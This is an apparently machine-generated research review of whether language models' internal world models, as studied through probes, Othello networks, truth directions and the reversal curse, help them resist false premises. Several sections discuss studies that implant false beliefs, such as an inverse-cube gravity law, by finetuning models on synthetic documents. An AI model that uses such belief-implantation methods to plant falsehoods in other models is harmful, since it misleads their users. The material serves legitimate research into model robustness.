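# Internal world-model structure in language models and resistance to false premises

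## What does it mean for a language model to have a world model and to resist a false claim?

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly estimating what comes next. In learning to do this from a very large body of writing, it picks up facts. It may also pick up some of the structure that links them, so that an answer about Paris agrees with an answer about France. Researchers call this internal structure a world model. People have tried to get models to treat false claims as true through misleading hints in a conversation, direct changes to a model's stored numbers, and further training on documents that all repeat the falsehood. A model with a richer world model might be harder to mislead by any of these means, but whether it is depends partly on what "world model", "belief" and "resistance" mean, and the literature uses all three loosely.

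### How a language model learns, and where a false claim can enter

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the prompt "New Orleans is in" to explain how a language model works. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a long series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the list for "Orleans" comes to reflect the "New" before it. A small neural network then transforms each list separately. The numbers the model computes at each layer are called its activations. The model uses the last list in the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. A good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one.

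Training adjusts the weights, the stored numbers that govern all these computations. The training program feeds the model the start of a passage, compares its probabilities with the token that followed, and shifts the weights slightly so that this token would have been more probable. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The error is about 4.6 if the probability was 1 per cent and about 0.1 if it was 90 per cent. Whether a statement is true affects this measure only insofar as true statements are easier to predict. Finetuning is a later, smaller round of training on chosen texts or on people's ratings of the model's answers.

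A false claim can therefore reach a model through the prompt or through the training data. A claim in the prompt leaves the weights fixed and affects only the activations for that conversation. In *Too Big to Fool*, for example, Samsami, Richter and colleagues (2024) took a multiple-choice question about why magnets stick to refrigerator doors and added a hint that the right answer was the smoothness of the door. The model processes the hint and its stored knowledge about iron in the same computation. A claim in the training data changes the weights, so its effect persists in later conversations that don't mention it. Both are false premises, but they need separate treatment because scale (the number of weights, or parameters) affects them differently. Samsami and colleagues found that larger models lose less accuracy to false hints, while Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe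 It or Not*, found that larger models take in false claims from training documents at least as readily as small ones.

### World models and connected representations

A world model, in the sense used from here on, is internal structure in a network that mirrors relations among things in the world, so that the network can derive many answers from it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give the idea a mathematical form. Let α be the process by which a state of the world w produces the input, and let f₁ be the part of the network that turns the input into activations. The activations contain a world model if some simple function g recovers from them a simplified description φ(w) of the world:

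g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner, where w is the real living room and φ(w) is the robot's state on a floor plan. The function g has to be simple because a complicated one could compute φ(w) itself and reveal little about the network. In practice, g is often a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's activations.

This alone would admit trivial cases, so Li and colleagues add conditions. A world model counts as learned only if an equally simple function cannot read the same description off the raw input, and as emergent only if the description is not already contained in the output that the task requires. It counts as causal if it makes a predictable difference to some aspect of the network's output. They cite a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which a single neuron tracked the reviewer's sentiment. When researchers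 held that neuron at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they held it at one, it wrote positive text. Such a test is needed because a property may be readable from the activations even if the network never uses it. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) keeps the core of this standard, requiring that the property be recoverable and contribute causally to predictions. For general-purpose systems, Li and colleagues expect at most local world models, which operate only in some contexts and may exist alongside cruder rules of thumb.

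A program can predict accurately without having a world model. For example, it could look up the next state of a tic-tac-toe board in a table without any model of the game. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the paths well, even for solar systems it had not seen. But when they finetuned it to output the gravitational force on a planet, its answers implied a nonsensical law, and a different one for different slices of the data. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) describes this as the gap between Kepler's geometric fits to the orbits and Newton's account of why planets follow them. The network learned from coordinates rather than language, so the result does not carry over directly to language models. But it suggests that a network that predicts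 orbits without any law of force would contain nothing that contradicts a false one.

Whether a fact is connected to others matters more than whether the model stores it. A connected representation is an internal encoding in which changing one piece of knowledge changes the model's answers about related matters. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021), an early attempt to test for this, checked whether changing one belief correctly changed the beliefs it entailed, and whether models treated logically neutral pairs as independent. Samsami and colleagues use "world model" more broadly, for all the knowledge encoded in a model's weights, so a large collection of isolated facts would qualify.

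### Belief

In this report, a model "believes" a claim to the extent that it answers, reasons and acts as if the claim were true. This definition implies nothing about whether the model is conscious. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses a similar definition, following the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in which a model believes something if it consistently outputs that thing, or text consistent with it, when asked directly.

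Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone can show whether a language model believes something. Offering bets can reveal what a person believes, but this doesn't work for a language model because it cannot collect the winnings. They propose looking inside the model for a representation of truth that is accurate, coherent under rephrasing and logical combination, uniform across subjects, and used in producing the output. Slocum and colleagues combine behavioural and internal evidence to measure what they call belief depth, the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like ordinary knowledge. They judge it by generality (whether the claim affects answers on related topics), robustness (whether it survives challenge) and internal representation. A model can meet any of these criteria to a greater or lesser degree. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues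 (2024) suggest that a model may have no single set of beliefs and may instead express those of different characters depending on context.

### Two rival predictions

One account of how a well-connected model should respond to a false claim comes from the philosophy of belief revision, which Hase and colleagues summarise. Information is easiest to accept when it is unrelated to existing beliefs. When it contradicts them, something has to be given up, and the standard advice is to give up whatever explains least. The philosophers W. V. Quine and J. S. Ullian described a "web of beliefs" in which core beliefs are harder to overturn than peripheral ones. Applying this to language models gives a *resistance prediction*. The better connected a model's beliefs are, the more of them a false claim contradicts and the harder the claim is to accept, so the model should reject it or keep it isolated,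 repeating it when asked and ignoring it elsewhere. If larger models are better connected, resistance should grow with scale. Samsami and colleagues start from a similar hypothesis about prompts, that larger models develop more robust world models and can use them to validate what they read.

The *absorption prediction* is based on how models learn. A better learner needs fewer examples to pick up a regularity and applies it more widely. For the purpose of reducing training error, a falsehood that a set of documents consistently asserts is a regularity like any other. Slocum and colleagues suggest that larger models took in the study's false claims at least as strongly as smaller ones because larger models generalise better from small amounts of finetuning data. On this view, connections spread the falsehood through the model and give it no protection.

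The disagreement is about whether anything in training checks new claims against what the model already knows. Hase and colleagues ask why finetuning on a few inputs and outputs should make a model revise its beliefs at all. In plain finetuning, only the new documents count towards the error. If they never mention tides, a wrong answer about tides doesn't add to it. A token that the model found improbable produces a larger error, which tends to cause a larger correction towards that token rather than a refusal. Resistance could still arise because the same weights serve many answers, and it may be easier for training to add a narrow exception than to rebuild everything that depends on the old fact. Prompts differ from training because the stored knowledge remains intact while the model processes the claim. The resistance prediction may therefore hold for prompts and the absorption prediction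 for training.

### Gravity and the golfer

Slocum and colleagues taught models false claims. One was that gravity follows an inverse cube law, so that doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the force to an eighth rather than the quarter that Newton's law gives. Another was that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a contract with the new LIV Golf league in 2022, when he actually joined and won the league's individual title that year.

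If gravity followed an inverse cube law, almost everything would change, starting with orbits. Toxvaerd (2022), in *Planetary systems with forces other than gravitational forces*, simulated planets under an inverse cube force and found the system unstable, without regular orbits. This is because the outward tendency of an orbiting body also falls off with the cube of the distance. If the two balance at one distance, they balance at every distance, so nothing brings a slightly disturbed planet back. *On the dimensionality of spacetime* credits Paul Ehrenfest with observing in 1917 that planetary orbits cannot be stable in a space of more than three dimensions. In a space of four dimensions, gravity would follow the same inverse cube law.

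Ignoring stability, setting an inverse-cube force equal to the force a circular orbit requires gives a period proportional to r², instead of the r^(3/2) given by Newton's law. If the constant is chosen to keep the Earth's year the same length, Jupiter, which is 5.2 times as far from the Sun, would take 27 years to orbit it instead of 12. Tides would also change, because they depend on the difference in pull between the near and far sides of the Earth, which would shrink with the fourth power of distance instead of the third. The Sun is about 390 times as far away as the Moon, so with masses and distances unchanged, its tide would shrink about 390-fold relative to the Moon's, and the fortnightly alternation of spring and neap tides would almost disappear.

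The golf claim disturbs a season's results, some prize money and a few news stories.

If the resistance prediction is right, a well-connected model should need many documents to learn the inverse cube law, or should end up reciting the formula while still saying that Jupiter takes twelve years to orbit the Sun. Models of any size should learn the golf claim easily, and the gap in difficulty between the two claims should widen as models become better connected. If the absorption prediction is right, larger models should learn both claims from fewer documents, and the gravity claim should affect a wider range of answers, such as those about tides, satellites or distant planets, because it has more related facts. Testing the golf claim alone would do little to distinguish the two predictions.

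In the gravity case, a model that recites the new formula but doesn't change its account of Jupiter's orbit may have kept two contradictory claims separate, or it may never have linked the formula to the orbit. To distinguish these, one would first have to check that the model could derive the orbit from the formula. There is also no complete list of what should change if a false claim were true. Hase and colleagues give the example of a moon made of cheese, whose consequences for the history of the solar system nobody could list. Slocum and colleagues face the same problem with gravity, since a new law might change the length of the year or some invented mechanism might preserve it. They deal with this by writing a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true and generating the training documents from it.

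### Implausibility, contradiction and doubt

Gravity and golf differ in more than the number of things they contradict, and three explanations for a model's resistance are easy to confuse.

*Low prior plausibility* means that the unmodified model rates the claim as unlikely. Slocum and colleagues measured this by asking the model for a rating from 1 to 10 and by taking the probability it gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions. A claim can score low for shallow reasons. For example, the inverse square formula for gravity appears word for word in many texts, so a model that had memorised it as a string of symbols, without representing what it implies for planets, would still rate an inverse cube formula as improbable.

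A claim has *many contradicted neighbours* if much else the model holds would have to change for the claim to fit. Slocum and colleagues class as egregiously false the claim that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, using frozen butter. This should conflict with what any model trained on recipes has learned, but little outside the kitchen depends on it. Only neighbours inside the model count, not facts about the world that it hasn't learned. Another of their claims is that the Syrian government crushed the uprising of December 2024. This contradicts a great deal of recent history, but it contradicts nothing in a model whose training data ended earlier, and such a model may well rate it the likelier outcome.

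*A general disposition to doubt* is a model's tendency to check or discount what a text asserts, whatever the subject. If it is indiscriminate, it will also make the model less likely to accept true statements, which is why Samsami and colleagues also gave their models correct hints. A model could have dense connections without this disposition. Slocum and colleagues conclude that models do not, by default, question the beliefs given to them. If so, a contradiction could exist in the weights without affecting what the model learns.

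This distinction affects what the experiments can show. Slocum and colleagues group their claims by plausibility, and they describe the least plausible group as conflicting with basic scientific or historical knowledge. If models adopt those claims less firmly, the reason may be the claims' connectedness or just their improbability. Separating the two would require pairs of claims to which a model assigns equally low probability and that differ only in how much else they would overturn.

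## Do larger or better-trained models have more connected internal representations?

The resistance prediction depends on the assumption that larger models link their knowledge more tightly. If they don't, a large model's acceptance of a false claim is not evidence against the protective effect of links, because the model may lack those links. Most of the evidence comes from linear probes, and much of the disagreement is about what a successful probe proves.

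### How a linear probe works

To build a probe for truth, a researcher writes hundreds or thousands of statements, labels each one true or false, and runs them through the model. For each statement, the researcher records the activations at one layer and one position in the text, often the full stop at the end. These activations are a list of several thousand numbers in the models discussed below. The probe is a separate classifier that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and converts the sum into a probability that the statement is true. The model's own weights stay fixed.

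Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, use a particularly simple version, the mass-mean probe. Let μ⁺ be the mean activation of the true statements and μ⁻ the mean activation of the false ones. The probe's weights are the difference between them:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

p(x) = σ(θᵀx)

Here x is the activation of a new statement minus the dataset average, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, with a mean of (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. Then θ is (2, 0) and the overall average is (2, 1). For a new statement with activation (2.8, 4), x is (0.8, 3), so its score is 1.6 and the probe gives it an 83 per cent chance of being true. Its second number is unusually high, but it doesn't affect the score because true and false statements have the same average on that number.

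Logistic regression, the more common method, finds the weights that best separate the training examples. It often classifies well, but if an unrelated feature such as topic partly overlaps with truth, it tilts the direction to cancel that feature out. The tilted direction may be a poorer guide to the one the model uses. When Marks and Tegmark test a mass-mean probe on statements of the same kind as its training data, they make a similar correction explicitly, replacing θᵀx with θᵀΣ⁻¹x, where Σ measures how the activations vary within each of the true and false groups.

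In an easy test, the researcher trains the probe on 80 per cent of the statements and scores it on the other 20 per cent. In a harder test, the researcher trains it on one subject, such as cities, and scores it on another, such as Spanish vocabulary. A probe that has learned some quirk of sentences about cities will fail the harder test.

Even a probe that passes both shows only that the information is present in a simple form. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, describe how a probe could learn the property itself instead of reading it from the model. If a model represented a city's position only by its country, a probe trained on latitudes could give each country feature a weight equal to that country's latitude and draw a passable map. The latitudes would then be stored in the probe's weights. Only an intervention on the activations, like the one on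 the sentiment neuron, can show that the model uses the property.

### A board inside a network

The first convincing demonstration of this kind used Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip the opposing discs they trap in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games made of random legal moves. The network received each game as a list of squares, without the rules or any indication that there was a board. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before. The researchers then removed every game that began with one of the four possible openings, about a quarter of all possible games, and trained the network again. The error rate was still only 0.02 per cent, so the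 network had not simply memorised games.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read off whether each square was empty, black or white. The best linear probe got 20.4 per cent of squares wrong, not much better than the 26.7 per cent for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. A slightly more complex, nonlinear probe got only 1.7 per cent wrong. They concluded that the network represented the board, though not in a simple linear form.

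Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the linear probes had been trained on the wrong labels. The network encodes each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, so a black disc changes category at every turn. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe reached 99.6 per cent accuracy on the same network, against 75.0 per cent for black and white. A low probe score can therefore mean that a network has organised the information differently, so a small model that scores worse than a large one may still represent the same information.

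Both groups also tested whether the network uses its representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction to the activations to flip a single disc, then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Without the intervention, the predictions had an average of 2.72 mismatches. Adding the direction cut this to 0.10, and Li and colleagues' more elaborate method cut it to 0.12. Flipping one disc changes which moves are legal on other squares, and the network's predictions changed accordingly. This makes the Othello board a connected representation in the full sense. It remains the cleanest example in this literature, although Othello has only 64 squares and one short set of rules.

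The network's internal board doesn't account for everything it does. Late in the game, the network often computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it also has a simpler method for nearly full boards, which runs in parallel with the main one.

Some evidence suggests that board representations improve with more training data and larger models. Li and colleagues trained a second network on about 112,000 games from human championships. Its best nonlinear probe had an error rate of 9.4 per cent, and its top predicted move was illegal 5.17 per cent of the time. Comparing it with the network trained on the larger dataset doesn't isolate the effect of data size, because championship players choose their moves, while the moves in the larger dataset were random. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons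 in OthelloGPT* (2025) cites earlier work that found a linear board representation even in transformers with one layer and one attention head, and a stronger one in deeper networks.

### Maps and dates in language models

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for similar structure in models trained on ordinary text. They collected the names of about 40,000 places around the world, 30,000 in the United States and 20,000 in New York City, along with historical figures, works of entertainment and newspaper headlines. They ran the names through Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters (7B, 13B and 70B) and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude, or the date. The table gives the share of the variation in the real coordinates or dates that the probe recovered for names left out of its training, where 1 is perfect.

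| What the probe predicts | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location, world | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 |
| Location, United States | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 |
| Location, New York City | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 |
| Death year of historical figures | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 |
| Date of news headlines | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 |

Results improve with model size in every row. The world map was already good at 7B, and the biggest gains are in New York City and the headlines, which had the most room for improvement. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better than linear ones.

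Gurnee and Tegmark also ran a test that bears more directly on whether the model has a geography or just a list of coordinates. They removed one country at a time from the probe's training data and checked where the probe then put the places in it. They scored each prediction by the fraction of other places that the probe put closer to the true location, so 0.5 is chance and 0 is perfect. The 7B and 70B models both scored 0.071 with every country included, and 0.170 and 0.164 with the country removed. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to the others but not in the right spot. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model has some coordinate system of its own, and that the probe memorises the conversion to latitude and longitude. Although the larger model held more precise locations, size made almost no difference to how well the probe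 placed regions it hadn't seen. The result for American states was similar (0.192 at 7B and 0.188 at 70B).

In the same study, Pythia, an older family of models, did much worse than Llama-2. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Pythia was trained on less text, 300 billion tokens compared with 2 trillion for Llama-2. This is only a plausible guess, because the two families also differ in other ways.

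Gurnee and Tegmark also found individual neurons that track place or time, and used simple interventions to check that the model relies on them. They call such representations ingredients of a world model but say they don't amount to a dynamic causal one. A probe that reads the latitude of Paris doesn't test whether moving Paris would change the model's answer about the distance to Lyon.

### A common direction for truth

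Truth is a more abstract property than latitude, and Levinstein and Herrmann showed that some earlier probes for it failed on statements containing the word "not". A probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" may be detecting the association between Paris and France, which is also present in "The city of Paris is not in France".

Marks and Tegmark assembled sets of simple statements in which the true statements are not always the ones whose words are most strongly associated. The statements covered cities, Spanish vocabulary and comparisons between numbers, and included negated and opposite versions. To find where the model might store the truth of a statement, they took a false one, "The city of Chicago is in Canada", and a true one with "Toronto" instead of "Chicago". They copied activations from the true run into the false run, one position and layer at a time, and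 recorded which copies shifted the model's output towards "true". One group of influential activations was at the end of the statement and its full stop, by which point the model had processed the whole sentence.

The layout of these activations changed with model size. In Llama-2-7B, number comparisons clustered by surface features, such as whether the word "eighty" appeared. In the 13B model, true and false statements separated, but the direction from false to true was opposite for "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. In the 70B model, both sets separated along a common direction. Probes trained on one subject also worked better on others in the two larger models. A probe trained only on "larger than" and "smaller than" statements classified Spanish translations as true or false with over 95 per cent accuracy. Marks and Tegmark infer that small models represent surface features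 and larger ones represent more abstract properties, possibly including truth.

The probes are detecting more than probable text, so the models do represent something relevant to truth beyond plausibility. Truth and the probability the 70B model gave the text were negatively correlated for negated statements about cities (−0.63), and more strongly so for negated Spanish vocabulary (−0.89). Probes trained to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some of these sets. This suggests that a model has at least some of the internal means to tell a claim's improbability from its conflict with other knowledge, a difficulty raised earlier.

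The intervention results are less consistent. Marks and Tegmark added the probe direction to the activations of false Spanish translations, or subtracted it from those of true ones. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labelled the altered statements as confidently as genuine ones of the other kind. For turning false into true, the mass-mean direction from city statements and their negations scored 0.85 in the 13B model and 0.81 in the 70B model, while directions found by logistic regression scored 0.33 and 0.61. Whether the causal effect grows with size thus depends on the method used to find the direction, and the case for growth rests mainly on the better transfer between subjects. A mass-mean direction taken from the likely and unlikely text also scored 0.70 in the 13B model, although a probe built from that text is poor at separating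 true statements from false ones. Marks and Tegmark could not fully explain this result.

Their study covers one family of models and uses uncontroversial statements, so the direction could equally represent "commonly believed" or "true". Researchers have since applied similar probes to falsehoods implanted by training. A more basic limitation is that a common truth direction doesn't show whether a model's representations are connected. It works like a label, and two statements can carry the same label without either depending on the other.

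### How a truth direction forms during training

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest that marking statements as true or false helps a model predict the next token, even though training doesn't explicitly require it. This is because true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a text that calls the Moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to go on to say that the Earth is flat. They checked this pattern on news articles in which annotators had judged whether each reported event happened. About 2.1 per cent of events were judged certainly false. If these were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be false 0.044 per cent of the time. The actual figure was 0.09 per cent, about twice as high.

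They then built the smallest setting in which the effect could appear. Each training example has two subjects and two attributes, as in "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that has memorised the facts but doesn't track reliability can do no better than give the second correct attribute a probability of about ρ every time. A model that checks the first pair can be confident after a correct one and uncertain after an incorrect one. When there are very many possible attributes, the saving in prediction error is

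H₂(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ)

This incentive is one bit per example when half the examples are true, and it falls to about 0.08 bits when 99 per cent are.

In a one-layer transformer, Ravfogel and colleagues could trace how the check works. Given "capital of France, Paris", the network uses the subject to recall the attribute it has memorised and subtracts the attribute it has just read. It does the reverse for the subject, recalling the one that goes with "Paris" and subtracting the one it read. If the pair is true, the recalled and observed items partly cancel and leave a shorter vector. Write ζ for the sum of these terms, g(x) for the correct attribute of subject x, and y for an incorrect one. Then

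‖ζ(x, g(x))‖² = ‖ζ(x, y)‖² − 2α₁α₂ − 2β₁β₂

where the α and β terms are the positive strengths with which the network recalls and subtracts subjects and attributes. The next step in the network rescales every vector to the same length. This amplifies whatever else is in a short vector, including the network's recall of the next attribute, so the network is more confident after a true pair than after a false one. The same rescaling makes true and false pairs linearly separable.

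A model can memorise facts long before it develops a truth encoding, which is relevant to what "better-trained" means. A small transformer trained from scratch on such data, with 99 per cent of examples true, memorised the facts in fewer than 1,000 batches. The truth encoding appeared abruptly after about 7,500. It still appeared when 99.9 per cent of the examples were true, but not when all of them were. Memorisation and the truth encoding developed in the same order in small transformers trained on short English sentences.

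Ravfogel and colleagues tested a full-sized model, Pythia-6.9B, using copies saved at different points in its training. They gave each copy four factual statements in a row, with the first three either all true or all false. The table shows how often the model completed the last statement correctly and how well a linear probe distinguished true contexts from false ones. The probe's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

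| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.467 |
| 5,000 | 43.5% | 0.648 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.754 |
| 60,000 | 77.2% | 0.802 |
| 100,000 | 83.5% | 0.818 |
| 143,000 (end) | 87.5% | 0.831 |

Since the architecture and the data source are the same throughout, this is better evidence on training than the comparison between Llama and Pythia. The truth signal gets stronger with training, but it rises along with the number of facts the model has memorised, without the clear delay seen in the small networks. Most of the gain comes in the first seventh of training. Ravfogel and colleagues also found no sign in Pythia that rescaling produces the separation, so the mechanism in large models may be different. Their analysis covers one model and one type of question, and they call it preliminary.

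Their account complicates the resistance prediction. In the toy model, a clash with stored knowledge shows up in the activations, which a resistant model would need, but the network then lowers its confidence in the next true statement. Llama-3-8B behaves similarly. It gave the correct answer in a third sentence about 4.5 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones. Pushing its activations in the direction of truth raised the probability again. So the model may use a detected falsehood as a clue that more are coming, which helps it predict the rest of an unreliable document. "True" in this work also means only that an attribute is the usual one for its subject in the training data, so a falsehood repeated often enough would count as true.

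### Do larger models converge on the same structure?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues argue that as models improve, they converge on a shared representation of the world, because their data all comes from the same world. To compare two networks, they find each item's nearest neighbours in each network's activations and count how many the two networks share. Among 78 vision models, the more capable ones had more similar representations. When language models were given captions and vision models were given the matching pictures, the language models that were better at predicting text also shared more neighbours with the vision models.

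The overlap between language and vision was still only about 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, and the researchers left open whether this is a strong match obscured by noise or a weak match. Their measure also only captures how similar the models' representations are. Two models could both place Paris near Lyon without either one revising one fact after learning that another had changed.

### Accurate predictions from an incoherent map

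The studies discussed so far start from the activations. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked only at which output sequences a model would allow, and reached a much less favourable conclusion. They converted taxi rides in Manhattan into turn-by-turn directions and trained transformers to predict the next turn. Nearly 100 per cent of the predicted turns were legal. The models usually found the shortest route between two intersections, and their current location seemed to be readable from their activations.

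High accuracy on the next step is a weak test of a world model. They illustrate this with an invented game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each holding 1,000, until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random keeps no record of the board, yet it makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions because a column is almost never full.

Vafa and colleagues test models on longer sequences in two ways. If two routes end at the same intersection, the model should accept the same onward journeys from both. If they end at different intersections, the model should correctly identify onward journeys that are possible from one but not the other. The taxi models did poorly on these tests. When the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by a model's outputs, it contained streets with physically impossible orientations and flyovers crossing above other streets.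 As a practical consequence, route-finding broke down when the researchers introduced detours. Models trained on Othello and on logic puzzles also did well on the usual tests but appeared much less coherent on the new ones.

This is hard to square with the Othello interventions until one asks what a network does with its board when it has to learn something new. The 2025 study by Vafa and colleagues, whose orbit-predicting network had no consistent law of gravity, tested exactly this. For Othello, they assigned each board position a random label of 0 or 1, finetuned the network on a small sample of games with those labels, and examined its predictions for other games. They repeated this many times with new labels. A network that learns in terms of boards should give the same answer for any two games that reach the same board. One of their measures is how often it does so:

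R-IB = E[ 1(m_D(x), m_D(x′)) | φ(x) = φ(x′) ]

Here m_D is the network after finetuning on dataset D, φ(x) is the board that game x leads to, and the indicator function 1 equals one when the two predictions match and zero when they don't. A second measure is needed to check that games reaching different boards don't always get the same answer, since a network that output 0 every time would score perfectly on the first.

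The networks were only weakly inclined to learn in terms of boards. They tended to group games by which moves were legal next, so they treated two different boards with the same legal moves as alike. This is compatible with Nanda and colleagues' finding that a trained network's predictions depend on its representation of the board, because the network may still generalize from a few new examples in some other way. The distinction is important for false claims because teaching a model through documents is a form of finetuning. A detailed representation of the world in the activations would give little protection if new training didn't use it. Networks varied in how far they learned in terms of the underlying state, and those that scored better on these measures also did better when finetuned on tasks that depended on that state.

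Language models also show signs of missing connections, even though they have read about streets and gravity, while the networks above learned from moves, turns or coordinates. The best-known sign is the reversal curse, which Berglund, Tong and colleagues described in 2023. A model finetuned on the statement that an invented person composed an invented piece of music could answer questions about the person, but when asked who composed the piece, it was no more likely to give that person's name than a random one. The same pattern appeared with real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. Models of every size and family they tested failed in this way, but they could easily reverse the original statement when it was in the prompt.

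Few links are simpler than the one between "A is the parent of B" and "B is the child of A". If training on one does not affect the other, a model can learn a false claim in one direction without interference from what it has learned in the other. The contrast with prompts also fits the distinction between the two predictions, since a model can connect a claim to its consequences while processing it in a prompt without storing the connection.

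### Fractured and entangled representations

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, dispute the assumption behind most work on scale that better performance must come from better internal representations. They propose that ordinary training tends to produce representations that are "fractured", with one concept split into separate copies for different contexts, and "entangled", with unrelated concepts interfering with each other. A comparable program would have slightly different copies of the same calculation in twenty places, and fixing one would break something else.

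The main demonstration uses very small networks that each draw a single picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and outputting its colour. Researchers can see everything such a network does by drawing each neuron's response across all pixels as an image. Kumar and colleagues started with a picture of a skull from Picbreeder, a website where visitors "bred" images by choosing which ones would have offspring. They then used gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights to reduce error, to train a network of equivalent structure to produce the same skull.

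The two networks produce nearly identical pictures but differ internally. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and later neurons build on it. Changing a single weight may alter the width of the skull's mouth or close one eye. In the trained network, symmetry is missing until the final layer, the neurons form irregular patterns, and changing a weight distorts the whole image. Kumar and colleagues think the order of discovery matters. Visitors to Picbreeder had found symmetry long before they found a skull, whereas gradient descent optimized directly for the finished picture.

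Kumar and colleagues have only behavioural hints about language models. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers, but got the same sum wrong in three out of three attempts when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese, as if it had separate procedures for stationery and animals. GPT-4 gets both right. They point out that GPT-4 may have a single procedure for counting, or it may have more separate procedures that together cover more cases. Correct answers are consistent with both explanations, so they don't show whether scale fixes the problem or only hides it.

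A follow-up has two of the same authors. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, train a second, smaller network to compress the activations of the first and reconstruct them. They add its reconstruction error to the ordinary training error:

L = L_task + λ · L_aux

The main network then has to do its task using activations regular enough for the small second network to compress, and λ sets the weight of this requirement. (The "UFO" in the title stands for "unified factored organizer", the paper's name for the second network.) Some networks trained this way to draw a butterfly developed far more symmetrical neurons, but the results varied between runs, and the best examples drew the butterfly's body slightly less well.

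Sheppard and colleagues also tested their method on a two-layer transformer learning division in modular arithmetic. Networks often memorise the training examples for this task quickly but learn the general rule much later. With a standard penalty on large weights, the median network needed 98,000 training steps to learn the rule. Adding the best version of the new method reduced this to 8,000, which suggests that more orderly representations help a network to generalise. The method was tested only on small models, so its effect on a language model is unknown.

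Sheppard and colleagues consider the evidence on large language models to be mixed. Several groups have found orderly internal structures for counting, colours and the days of the week. But Sheppard and colleagues also cite a finding that GPT-5's success at following instructions fell by 18.3 per cent when researchers changed the prompt in ways that didn't affect its meaning. They suggest that models may have unified representations of subjects with plenty of training data and fractured ones elsewhere. If so, asking how connected a model is overall would be too coarse, because the same model might have a unified representation of gravity and a fractured one of professional golf. A larger model might differ mainly in having unified representations of more subjects.

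### Readable structure and dependence between facts

*Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) introduced the most direct measure of connection, a belief graph in which each point is a claim. The researchers change the model's verdict on one claim, check its verdicts on all the others, and draw an arrow to each claim whose verdict changed. Unlike a probe, this captures dependence between claims. The models tested had well under a billion parameters and showed only limited amounts of the consistency expected of beliefs.

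Showing that larger models are better connected would take more than counting the arrows between claims in a graph, because entanglement between unrelated claims adds arrows too. For example, if changing a claim about tides also changed a claim about tennis, the graph would be denser but the model would be worse. A test would need to count correct and spurious arrows separately, in models of several sizes trained on the same data. Overwriting single facts and checking how related facts change comes closest to this.

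Probing studies suggest that larger models are more connected in another sense. Linear probes recover places and dates more accurately from larger Llama-2 models, and these models represent the truth of very different statements along more nearly the same direction. In Pythia-6.9B, a truth signal also grows across training checkpoints. A model could show all of this if its facts were individually accurate and uniformly labelled but largely independent of each other. The prediction that more connected models better resist false premises requires facts that depend on each other, so that a false claim about gravity conflicts with what the model has learned about orbits. The Othello network has this kind of dependence among the squares of its board. For language models, neither probing studies nor similarity measures show that such dependence increases with size, and in the reversal curse it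 was missing at every size tested.

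## What happens to related knowledge when a single fact is overwritten?

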